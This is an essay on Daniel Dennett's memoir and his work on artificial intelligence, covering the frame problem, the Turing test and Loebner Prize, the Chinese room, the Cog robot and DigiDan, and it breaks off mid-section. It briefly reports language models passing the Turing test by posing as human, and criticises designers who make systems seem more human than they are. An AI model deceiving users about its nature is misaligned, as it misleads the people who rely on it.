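# Daniel Dennett's memoir I've Been Thinking and his reflections on artificial intelligence

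## The book, and how Dennett came to artificial intelligence

*I've Been Thinking* is the autobiography of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who taught for most of his career at Tufts University, near Boston, and died on 19 April 2024. He wrote about consciousness, free will, evolution and religion, and held throughout that a mind is made up of a great many mindless physical parts. That view gave him a lasting interest in artificial intelligence (AI), and from the 1960s on he spent much of his time with the people building it. W. W. Norton published the memoir in the United States on 3 October 2023, according to Kirkus Reviews, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same year. A Penguin paperback followed in 2025, with a tribute by Dennett's friend Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

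Dennett (2023) divided *I've Been Thinking* into four parts: "Off to a Fast Start", "Other Minds", "My Odyssey" and "Academic Battles". The third part has the chapter most plainly about AI, "The Turing test as more than a thought experiment". In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The third part also has chapters on the Curricular Software Studio, which Dennett co-directed at Tufts, and on the Center for Cognitive Studies, his research base there.

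Dennett meant the book to teach. The prologue promises "the secrets of my success", meaning his working habits. In *Daniel Dennett in conversation* (2023), he told Prospect that he wanted to collect the stories of how he had figured things out, because he thought his methods were "a better way of doing philosophy" than the usual ones. One of those habits, looking for how a trick is done, matters for the AI story. Dennett liked a remark by Lee Siegel, who wrote a book on Indian street magic, that people use "real magic" to mean miracles, which don't exist, and not the magic that conjurors can actually do. In the prologue, Dennett says his heroes were people with hunches about how the tricks are done.

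### Oxford and Irvine

In the memoir's prologue, Dennett traces his approach to his 1965 Oxford dissertation, where he decided that evolution by natural selection, working on many levels, was the only way to make sense of the mind. He had told the story at more length in *Daniel Dennett*, a two-part autobiography for the magazine *Philosophy Now* in 2008. He recalled that some graduate students were discussing what to say about a person who tries to raise an arm that has gone to sleep. Dennett, who knew nothing about nerves, suggested finding out what science knew about it, and they stared at him in disbelief. He then asked a friend in medicine what brains are made of, and the friend drew him some neurons. A neuron has many inputs and a branching output that can change. It struck Dennett at once that networks of them could learn "by a sort of evolutionary process".

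Dennett liked this account because it left nobody in charge. If thinking consists of handling ideas, someone in the head apparently has to read and sort them, and that reader then needs a mind too. A network that improves by a kind of selection needs no such reader. Dennett didn't claim to have been first, and one of his examiners, the neuroanatomist J. Z. Young, was already writing a book on the same idea. He didn't claim much for the detail either. In a 1988 essay, *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, he offered his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), as a good example of "vague theorizing" about the kind of network that AI researchers were by then building.

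Computers entered Dennett's thinking through the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam's paper "Minds and Machines" (1960) compared mental states to the logical states of a computing machine, which can be described without knowing what the machine is made of. Dennett found it "positively earthshaking" and set out to build on it. Then a contact at Harvard sent him Putnam's next paper on the subject, still unpublished, and later the one after that. Each time, Putnam had already reached the ideas Dennett was developing.

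In 1965 Dennett took a job at the University of California, Irvine. Journals rejected the first chapter of his thesis about a dozen times, and he began to doubt that he would succeed as a philosopher. According to the second part of *Daniel Dennett*, an AI researcher named Julian Feldman stormed into his office one day with a report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and asked what he thought of it. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had hired Dreyfus to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and that Dreyfus instead attacked the whole enterprise.

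In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began with the field's record, which he read as early success followed by grand predictions and then very little progress. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice took 35 moves to beat the chess program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written. Dreyfus considered machine translation the clearest failure, and five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

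Dreyfus thought these troubles all arose because programs work through possibilities by rule, while people have ways of avoiding that work. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and notices where the danger lies without checking each square. Dreyfus called this awareness fringe consciousness. People also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they settle on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence without listing everything it could mean. He distinguished four types of intelligent activity and thought that only two could be programmed, because the others depend on these abilities. Real progress on those, he believed, would require "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype was the human brain.

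Dennett said he disagreed "quite fundamentally", and Feldman told him to write it up and publish it. *Machine Traces and Protocol Statements* (Dennett, 1968) appeared in the journal *Behavioral Science* and was his first publication. The title refers to Newell and Simon's method for checking whether a program solves problems as people do. They compared a protocol, a person's running report of his own thinking, with a trace, the record of the program's steps on the same sort of problem. Dreyfus had criticised that method, and Tufts's catalogue lists introspection among the subjects of Dennett's article. Dreyfus's case relies heavily on how chess or reading seems to the person doing it. Dennett's considered view, which he set out at length in *Cognitive Wheels* in the 1980s, was that people have access only to "the upper surface" of their own information processing, so someone who notices no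 searching may still be searching.

That is a good reply to an argument from introspection. But it doesn't address Dreyfus's list of stalled programs, and Simon's ten years did pass without a computer champion. Seymour Papert of MIT also issued a rebuttal in January 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

Newell, whose programs had been Dreyfus's main target, came to Irvine to give talks and struck up a conversation with Dennett, who "was hooked". In the memoir's prologue, Dennett says he never had to go to scientists "philosopher's hat in hand", because they sought him out. The Feldman and Newell stories fit that. The 2008 account adds a less flattering reason for his attachment to AI. He couldn't get his ideas across to other philosophers. He was lonely at Irvine, and he spent more happy hours talking about AI or the biology of the brain than about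 philosophy.

### The intentional stance, and competence without comprehension

One of the ideas he couldn't get across was the intentional stance, his name for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He introduced the term in an essay on free will, "Mechanism and Responsibility". He recalled in 2008 that when he tried the idea out in a seminar at Irvine, every colleague but one sharply criticized him.

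His simplest example is a thermostat, which "wants" to keep the room at a certain temperature and regularly updates its "belief" about what the temperature is. (The quotation marks are Dennett's.) This is enough to predict that it will turn on the heating when the room gets cold. The stance adds little here, since anybody can learn how a thermostat works. It is more useful for a chess computer, which "knows" the rules, has true "beliefs" about where the pieces are, and "wants" to win. Its opponent cannot follow the operations inside it but can still predict that it will take a queen left undefended for no good reason, because a player who wanted to win would do so. The prediction requires no information about the circuits or the program, and it does not explain how the machine manages to play.

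Part of Dennett's answer to that further question was what he later called competence without comprehension: doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. Evolution has produced many cases. A *Sphex* wasp checks her burrow before she drags her prey inside, which looks like prudence. But if someone moves the prey slightly while she is checking, she drags it back and checks again, over and over. Natural selection gave her a routine that usually works, though neither she nor natural selection understands burrows. In computing, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which even Dreyfus praised, beat a former Connecticut champion although nothing in it understood what a game is. It looked some moves ahead, scored the resulting positions on a set of measures and picked a move.

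This also means that a theory of the mind doesn't need a clever clerk in the head to do the reading. If simple operations can add up to good checkers, the theory can break the clerk down into parts that don't have to understand anything. Dennett credited AI with showing philosophers this, though in a note to the 1988 essay he allowed that computer science in general might deserve the credit.

### Palo Alto, 1979–80

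Dennett published his papers from the 1970s as a book, *Brainstorms*, in 1978. The next year he joined a group of six at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in Palo Alto, California, to work on AI and philosophy. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who created the programming language LISP, led the group. Patrick Hayes, Zenon Pylyshyn and Robert Moore were the other AI researchers, and John Haugeland was the other philosopher. McCarthy had hoped for a seventh member, Marvin Minsky of MIT.

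McCarthy justified the project by arguing that AI and philosophy each had something the other lacked. A program's behaviour is precisely defined, yet people often need mental words to say what they know about it. His example was an operating system that wrongly "believes" that a user doesn't want to run his program. Programmers had to spell out what a machine needs to know, which quickly raises philosophical questions. A program that plans a trip has to know that travel agents know the airline schedules, that nobody can say in advance which gate a connecting flight will leave from, and that a traveller can easily find out on the day. McCarthy wanted the group to ask what such everyday knowledge of time, cause and action consists of, and whether AI could get by without the deeper account philosophers sought, but he promised the funders no particular result.

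Dennett's 2008 account of the year is rueful. He wrote that it would have been hard to pick AI researchers more attuned to philosophy, or philosophers more attuned to AI than Haugeland and himself, yet "we often talked past each other without realizing it". He worked out some of what was driving the AI people only late in the year.

McCarthy's notes from early 1980, *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, support Dennett's account. The frame problem is the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which consequences of an action matter without checking them all. McCarthy and Hayes had coined the term for a narrower puzzle about logic. The notes for a meeting on 28 January begin with the question of why philosophers should be interested in the problem. "Dan says yes, and John H. still has questions," McCarthy wrote. He added that the question of its relation to philosophy "was interrupted many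 times, but eventually began to fly", and that the group would continue on Friday. So well into the fellowship year, they were still working out why philosophy was relevant. The AI researchers also disagreed among themselves. Hayes thought the frame problem was separate from the other difficulties and easier, while McCarthy suspected it was only a small part of a larger problem, "the left ear of the elephant".

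McCarthy also tried to say what kind of problem it was, using the example of spilled coffee. If a news report said that a spilled cup had scalded three fellows of the Center to death, everyone would know that this couldn't happen, without measuring the cup or solving any equations. The facts behind that judgement don't belong to psychology, because a robot would need the same ones. They don't belong to physics as usually practised either, because it only requires that its laws give the right answer from accurate measurements. McCarthy wanted to know how to write such knowledge down, while Dennett became more interested in how anyone finds the right piece of it in time.

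Dennett also met Hofstadter during his year in Palo Alto, though their accounts differ. In 2008, Dennett wrote that Hofstadter visited, introduced himself and promptly proposed that they edit an anthology about the mind together. Dennett was reluctant at first, but Hofstadter persisted. In his tribute in the memoir's paperback, Hofstadter says he wrote a letter first, fired up by "Where Am I?", a story in *Brainstorms*. By his account, the two then had lunch at the Stanford golf course around Christmas 1979, and Dennett took to the idea "right off the bat". They went on to edit *The Mind's I* (1981), a collection of stories and essays that sold very well and, Dennett wrote, changed his life.

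### R1, R1D1 and R2D1

Dennett gave his own account of the frame problem in "Cognitive Wheels," a paper that opens with a fable. McCarthy dated the paper to 1982, and it appeared a few years later in *Minds, Machines and Evolution*, a collection edited by Christopher Hookway.

A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 is blown up. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but it had not concluded that pulling out the wagon would bring out the bomb.

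The designers decide that their next robot must work out the side effects of its actions as well as the intended ones. They build R1D1, the robot-deducer, and put it in the same situation. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just after the robot starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels.

So the designers teach the next model, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant. It is still putting them on a list when the bomb goes off again.

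R2D1 fails because it has to consider something before it can mark it as irrelevant. Dennett quotes Minsky, who had made the same complaint about systems built on logic. Minsky argued that even with added axioms about relevance, such a system still derives all the unwanted theorems, along with "annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

The narrower puzzle that McCarthy and Hayes had named shows up as soon as one writes the logic out. A planner of this kind describes a situation *s* in sentences and deduces what the situation will be after an action. It therefore needs axioms for what stays the same. McCarthy's notes have this one for colour:

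$$\forall u\,x\,y\,s\;\big[\mathrm{color}(u,\mathrm{result}(\mathrm{move}(x,y),s)) = \mathrm{color}(u,s)\big]$$

In words, moving *x* onto *y* leaves the colour of every object *u* unchanged. Picking something up and giving it away each need their own colour axiom. The programmer can't declare that colours never change, because the robot may someday paint something. With 100 properties and 50 kinds of action, the programmer could need up to 5,000 axioms, nearly all of them for properties that an action doesn't change.

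STRIPS, a planning system from the research institute SRI, avoided this by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. R1 made more or less the same mistake. McCarthy illustrates the problem with the sentence "Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston". Pat's wife, car or clothes may have gone too, depending on whether Pat was moving house or taking a trip.

Dennett thought all this was a small part of what he called, after a phrase of Hayes's, "the whole pudding". His example is a person making a midnight snack. To get a turkey sandwich and a beer to an armchair, the person relies on knowing that the turkey will travel with the plate, that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. Nobody thinks about these things, and philosophers had not noticed that anyone needed to know them. AI researchers had to notice, because a computer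 starts out with no knowledge.

Dennett argues that this is not just the old problem of induction, of how past experience can justify expectations about the future. His argument is short, and I think it is the best part of the paper.

Perfect knowledge of the odds would not solve R1D1's problem. The robot might believe, correctly, that the wagon's wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It would still have to recognize that the belief about the bomb is the one that matters before the bomb goes off.

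The most promising repair at the time was to let a program assume that nothing unusual was going on, and retract its conclusion if it learned otherwise. In ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old proof, so McCarthy and others were devising "non-monotonic" logics in which it could. Dennett granted that this work might clarify what any thinker has to be able to do, but he doubted that brains do it that way. His title refers to this doubt. A cognitive wheel is a design that may be brilliant as technology but is "profoundly unbiological", as wheels are, since hardly anything in nature rolls on them. He admitted that the notion was vague.

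He had also softened towards Dreyfus. Many of Dreyfus's complaints, he now wrote, "hover quite systematically in the neighbourhood of the frame problem", even though Dreyfus never mentioned it by name. But Dennett did not see the frame problem as a reason to give up on AI. People do make midnight snacks, he argued, so anyone who hopes to explain thinking has the same problem, and AI deserved the credit for finding it.

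McCarthy replied in February 1985, in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. He was pleased to find a philosopher "in a helpful frame of mind" and agreed with almost all of Dennett's paper, joking that its "most repugnant feature" was its acceptance of mayonnaise in turkey sandwiches. He especially liked Dennett's comparison of philosophers to people who explain the trick of sawing a lady in half by saying that the magician only makes it look that way, and who add that how he does so is not their department.

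McCarthy's serious objection was to the name. He wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow puzzle, which he considered essentially solved by non-monotonic reasoning, and suggested calling the general one the prediction problem. He also faulted Dennett's image of a walking encyclopedia that walks off a cliff despite its knowledge of cliffs and gravity. McCarthy pointed out that an encyclopedia with no mechanism to use its contents won't even walk. Dennett would hardly have disagreed, since his point was that knowledge is useless to an agent that can't find the right piece of it. And McCarthy conceded that the mechanism he had in mind, a program that reasons from what it knows to what it should do, did not exist, and that building one faced "poorly understood difficulties". The two were therefore closer on the general problem than their disagreement over the name suggests.

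By 1988 Putnam, whose early papers had done so much to draw Dennett to AI, was arguing that the field had taught philosophers nothing important about the mind. Dennett replied that a hard new problem is as valuable as a solution, and that the frame problem was AI's best contribution to philosophy. He thought Plato had almost seen it when he compared a man's knowledge to birds in an aviary, which the man owns but still has to catch. Dennett granted that Putnam might well be right that many of the current AI projects were hopeless. AI researchers would answer "Build it and see," he wrote, while philosophers would try to settle which ones were hopeless with more argument.

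## The Turing test, the Chinese room and the robot Cog

### The quick probe

The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. He expected that by 2000 an average judge would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Philosophers objected that the game measures only behaviour, and that a good enough imitation could win without thinking.

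Dennett's main defence of the test was *Can Machines Think?*, a 1985 essay reprinted in a 2004 anthology on Turing. He compared the test to a quick way of telling whether a city is great, which is to check whether a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly has much else, so the visitor needn't check everything. A small town could cheat by hiring some musicians and a cook and borrowing a painting, but it would have no reason to unless there were prizes for passing.

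Dennett thought conversation was a quick probe of the same kind. He assumed that nothing could win Turing's game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. His best example came from the AI researcher Terry Winograd. City councilmen refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar allows either reading in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about councils, demonstrators and what each is likely to want. A judge who asks a machine who "they" were is therefore also testing its knowledge of politics, and can ask about an unrelated subject next.

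Dennett tested CYRUS, a program by Janet Kolodner that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state. It could report when Vance's wife had last met the wife of the Israeli prime minister. But when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it couldn't answer yes or no.

The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. But the table would be too large to build. If a judge has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, thirty turns can go 10⁹⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's example shows that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't refute a claim about machines that somebody could build. Dennett answered the complaint about behaviour in *Turing's Brainchild*, a late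 introduction to Turing's paper. He argued that Turing was being scientific, because whatever thinking is, it should have effects that people can observe. He compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which shows whether the ball went in.

All this depends on the judge being free to ask anything. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a notice for an AI mailing list, reports Dennett's view that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and his warning that weakened versions were everywhere.

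### The Loebner Prize

A few years later Dennett was running a simplified version of the Turing test himself. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test, and a smaller prize each year for the best entry. The memoir has a chapter on turning the thought experiment into a real one, a story Dennett and others had also told elsewhere. In his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test*, Dennett wrote that he chaired the prize committee in the contest's second, third and fourth years, and he called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of what Turing proposed.

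The computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee at the first contest, held in Boston on 8 November 1991. According to his *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), the committee knew that no program had any chance in an open conversation, so it added two rules. Each contestant chose a single topic, and the judges had to stick to it. The judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

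Ten members of the public with no special knowledge of computers judged six programs. Equipment failures cut the number of human participants from four to two and each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The judges ranked the programs and people from least to most human, and on average they put both people above all the programs. But each judge also divided the ranking into supposed machines and supposed humans, and eight of the sixty verdicts on programs were wrong. In five of those, a judge took the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub, for a human. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know that much about the subject.

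Weintraub's program mostly repeated the judge's words with the pronouns switched, a trick from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. This worked because Weintraub had entered it under the topic "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense could pass as whimsy. Shieber thought the whole contest a mistake, but he considered this an elegant use of a loophole and believed that Weintraub deserved to win.

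Half the judges mistook Weintraub's program for a person, while Turing had predicted that only three in ten would be fooled. But when Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and seeing whether the program repeated it later. The rules forbade quick probes of this kind, which were the reason Dennett gave for trusting the test.

Dennett and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow proposed a qualifying round for the Loebner Prize, modelled on figure skating, where competitors once had to trace set figures before the free programme. Entrants would first have to handle problems such as ambiguous pronouns and arguments with unstated premises, and only those who did well would go on to the public round. Dennett resigned because Loebner "would have none of it", as he told Salon in *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003). He said that serious laboratories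 would never enter under the existing rules, because an inferior program could win.

Salon's writer thought this was snobbery, meant to get rid of hobbyists who kept embarrassing the professionals. That may be partly true, since the professionals had little better to enter. But the pronoun test was fair, and it stayed hard for a long time. In a 2016 contest built from sentences like the one about the councilmen, the best entry scored 58%, when guessing would have scored about half. In *I've Been Thinking*, Dennett also quotes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". Loebner's contest is a good example, because the prize encouraged people to build programs that, like the town with the borrowed Rembrandt, would do well on the test without having the quality it was meant to detect.

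Programs have since passed the test without a restricted topic. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people talk for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona, convinced the judges that it was the human 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, did so 56% of the time. ELIZA scored 23%, and the far more capable GPT-4o scored 21%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where researchers expected the language and culture to make the test harder for a language model. In 36 completed games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

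In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit and got the opposite result, with only one participant misidentifying the machine. They used the older GPT-4, so it's hard to say how much the extra time mattered. GPT-4o's score matters more to Dennett's argument, because the model could easily explain the councilmen's pronoun and still did no better than ELIZA. Passing evidently takes a convincing manner as well as intelligence. This doesn't refute Dennett, who claimed only that whatever passes must be able to do much else, as GPT-4.5 can. But nearly a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, were wrong, which suggests that many judges were not using the test well.

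### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that even a perfect score on the Turing test wouldn't prove that a computer understood anything. In a thought experiment he published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters. He looks up the shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker. He understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either.

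He later turned the story into a short argument, which Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, set out in order to attack:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: they sort and rearrange symbols by their form.
2. Syntax is not the same as meaning and is not enough to produce it.
3. Minds have contents, which is to say that thoughts mean something.

Searle's conclusion is that having a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

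Dennett rejected all three premises in the sense Searle's argument required. The first is true of a program on a shelf, but that program can't even add two and two. A running program is a physical process that has effects and runs at a certain speed. Dennett thought the second premise was false of such a process. He held that if symbols successfully guide a system's dealings with the world, they have the only kind of meaning there is. He could accept the third premise if it meant only that people have beliefs about things. But Searle meant contents that belong to a mind intrinsically, regardless of what they enable it to do. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't include such contents, and he thought brains lacked them just as computers do.

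The usual answer to the Chinese room is the systems reply, which Dennett and Hofstadter championed in *The Mind's I*. On this view, understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of man, rules and records, just as a person understands English though none of her neurons does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, or "internalize" the system, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* puts it. Searle argued that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese, even with the whole system inside him.

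Dennett objected that the story hides how much the program would have to do. To answer like a native speaker, it would need everything the quick probe tests for, including the knowledge about councils and permits. The man would carry out an enormous number of steps for each reply, and there is no reason to expect him to learn from them what the reply was about. If he memorised the rules, his head would contain a system that could discuss Chinese politics even though he couldn't, and his word would be poor evidence about that system. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that gets people to feel a conclusion without giving them an argument for it. He recalled in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996) that he coined the phrase as a criticism of Searle's room, though he later applied it to thought experiments he admired.

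The systems reply shows that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the system fails to understand it. It doesn't show that the system does understand, and for that Dennett needs his case against the second premise, as Searle saw. Dennett had been criticising the argument in print since 1980. The two men argued over it in The New York Review of Books in 1982, after Searle reviewed *The Mind's I* there, and again in 1995. Dennett complained that Searle had repeated the argument for fifteen years without answering his objections in detail. Searle replied that he had reread *Fast Thinking* and found no serious attempt to refute the premises. He said Dennett assumed that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them, which the room was meant to put in doubt. He also denied that the argument was about conscious understanding in particular, since the man doesn't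 understand Chinese in any way.

*Fast Thinking* is less one-sided than this exchange suggests. Dennett doubted that the right programs could run on anything except organic brains, because other hardware would probably be too slow. Intelligence is no use if it recognizes danger too late. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred thousand times more than the best parallel computers of the day. Supercomputers reached that figure in 2008, but the brain's true figure might be much higher if neurons also compute with their internal molecules. Dennett and Searle therefore both thought that the brain's physical powers mattered, but they disagreed about why. Searle thought these powers produced meaning and that no program could supply them. Dennett thought they made the program run fast enough, which another material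 might also do.

### Cog

One answer to Searle was to put the computer in a robot, so that its symbols would be connected to things it could see and touch. Searle had replied in 1980 that signals from a camera would just be more symbols for the man to shuffle. In the 1990s Dennett joined a team building such a robot, called Cog, at MIT's AI laboratory. Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein directed the project.

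Dennett (1994) described Cog in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* while graduate students were still building the robot. It was about the size of an adult and had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs, and its hips were bolted to a stand. Each eye had one camera for fine detail and another for a wide view. The eyes could fix on about three points a second, compared with four or five for human eyes. It had four microphones for ears because this made locating sounds easier than using two carefully shaped ears. Its "brain" was 64 processors working in parallel, each roughly equal to a Macintosh II with a megabyte of memory. Three large red buttons in the room would stop it if it was about to hurt someone, though the team hadn't agreed what stopping should involve. Cutting the power would make its arms crash down on whatever was underneath.

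The team planned to give Cog a childhood. It would start with a few built-in dispositions, including a special interest in faces and a desire to keep its "mother" in view, a role for which several of the students were candidates. Motors stuck out of its elbows, and it had sensitive skin there so that it could learn not to bang them. It would have no built-in grammar. Visitors would spend hours talking to it, and it would pick up language from them if it could. Unlike natural selection, the team could copy whatever one Cog learned into the next as an innate ability.

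Dennett, the team's philosopher, wanted to use Cog as an aid to thought experiments. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) observed that in a philosopher's thought experiment "the batteries never go dead" and the robot always does what the theory requires, whereas people who have to build a robot find out what the theory left out. He also expected Cog to turn some old arguments into practical questions. If it ever used the word "Chicago", people could ask whether it knew what it was talking about, just as they would with a small child. If it ever held a real conversation, its own reports might be a better guide to what was happening inside it than the team's monitors, because by then it would have redesigned itself so much.

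Dennett was more careful about consciousness than his title suggests. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way people are, and said that this wasn't the aim. But he hoped the robot would have language, and he admitted that the team was gambling on 64 processors being enough. If that was too few by even a factor of ten, the project would be "forlorn".

Cog didn't get close to language. By the end of the 1990s it could find faces, reach for and point at things it saw, turn a crank and play with a Slinky. Work on it stopped in the early 2000s, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. The project trained people who went on to build robots that interact with people. Epstein mentions two of them in his introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test*: Cynthia Breazeal, whose robots could recognise emotions from tone of voice, and Brian Scassellati, whose group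 said in 2007 that its robot had learned to recognise itself in a mirror. The team had also bet that a robot could pick up everyday knowledge by living among people, which would save programmers from entering millions of facts by hand. The machines that eventually acquired such knowledge had no bodies and learned it from text instead.

In the memoir, Dennett takes a different lesson from Cog, about how people react to such a robot. He had noticed their reactions by 1995, when Cog's cameras could already turn towards someone who entered the room and follow them. Nothing behind the cameras deserved to be called seeing, but members of the team still found the robot's gaze unsettling, and he wrote that it could be "heart-stopping" for a newcomer who stared into Cog's eyes. He compared this to looking into a cot and feeling that a newborn baby is somebody. People can't help having that feeling,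 and with babies it is a fairly good guide.

Dennett puts this more bluntly in the memoir: "Don't trust your 'intuitions'!" He writes that few people would eat oysters if they opened to reveal a smiley face and long, blinking eyelashes, and that apples with chubby, dimpled faces would disconcert even vegans.

This is a good point against anyone who decides by feel that a robot is conscious. It also works against Searle, though Dennett doesn't make that connection in the passage. The sense that nobody in the room understands Chinese may come partly from the fact that a room full of paper has no face. But the point is also a problem for the Turing test, because the judges who fell for Weintraub's program were responding to appearances too. Dennett could fairly answer that they were following rules against probing further. People who met Cog were free to probe, and a few minutes of trying to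 get it to do anything besides gaze at them would have been enough to correct the impression.

### Minsky and Papert

Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher whom McCarthy had wanted for the Palo Alto group, had no patience with the Loebner contest and offered a mock prize for getting rid of it. The memoir describes him looking through the music on Dennett's piano. Dennett was going through a ragtime phase and had a nearly complete collection of Scott Joplin's music. After a few minutes Minsky told him, "I see you like music that's *obvious*." Dennett thought this rather rude, but agreed that ragtime is often gloriously obvious and said this was part of its charm.

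Minsky's closest colleague at MIT was Seymour Papert, who had written the 1968 rebuttal of Dreyfus. In 1969, he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks cannot do, which many researchers took as a reason to give up on such networks. Dennett had liked these networks early on and still did. He told Brockman that they were "ultimately evolutionary", since they improve by adjusting many connections at once. He was also fond of Pandemonium, an early program by Oliver Selfridge in which many simple "demons" compete to deal with each problem, and he thought that human speech might come about similarly, with no one in charge.

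Minsky had a similar theory, the society of mind, in which a mind consists of many small, mindless agents. In a comment that Brockman printed at the head of Dennett's chapter, Minsky called Dennett "our best current philosopher" and the next Bertrand Russell. "Of course," he added, "Dan doesn't understand my society-of-mind theory, but nobody's perfect."

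## What he revised: language models and counterfeit people

### Tools, not colleagues

In March 2019, Dennett debated the philosopher David Chalmers before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) contains the transcript. Dennett said that conscious AI is possible in principle, since people are conscious and people are "robots made of robots made of robots", but that "we're not going to see it". He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but will never be built because it would cost too much and be foolish. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, and he thought artificial ones would be worse.

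Dennett wanted "smart tools" and not "artificial colleagues", because a colleague can take moral responsibility for a decision and no AI was close to being able to. He feared that people would hand over important decisions to systems that were merely good at finding patterns, and would lose the skills they stopped using, as drivers with GPS forget how to read a map. He also complained that the test proposed by Turing, one of his heroes, rewards deception, and that designers had since been making their systems seem more human than they were. He called this "Disneyfication" and "false advertising", and gave Siri and IBM's Watson as examples. He expected it to be worst in the care of old people, who would want company as well as someone to brush their teeth.

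Chalmers doubted that AI would stay a tool. Navigation software used to only show drivers a route, he said, but a Tesla could now follow the route by itself on a freeway. Armies and stock traders would have much stronger reasons to take slow humans out of the loop. Dennett had no real answer. If Chalmers was right, he said, "we're in for a very bad future indeed", but he thought that future was a long way off. He estimated that Watson was a fraction of one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI, and said that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work.

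Chalmers had the stronger position in that exchange, since companies now sell language models as agents that carry out tasks on their own. But he didn't foresee how quickly this would happen either, and he told the same audience that AI would not reach general human intelligence within twenty years.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question about whether there was any middle ground between conscious beings and tools. Dennett agreed that a system could be very intelligent without being conscious "in any interesting way". It would lack the ability to examine its own inner states, then examine that examination, and so on without limit. He thought only humans had this ability. So by 2019 he had separated intelligence from consciousness, and his later change of mind concerned only intelligence.

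### DigiDan

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser made a language model of Dennett with his help. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, further on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles, and nicknamed the result DigiDan (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023). Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The researchers put the same questions to DigiDan and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have given offence, but they did not select answers for quality.

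Judges saw Dennett's answer mixed in with DigiDan's four and had to pick the real one, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5. The experts and blog readers rated how much it sounded like Dennett, and the ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of him, rated how much it sounded like a real philosopher.

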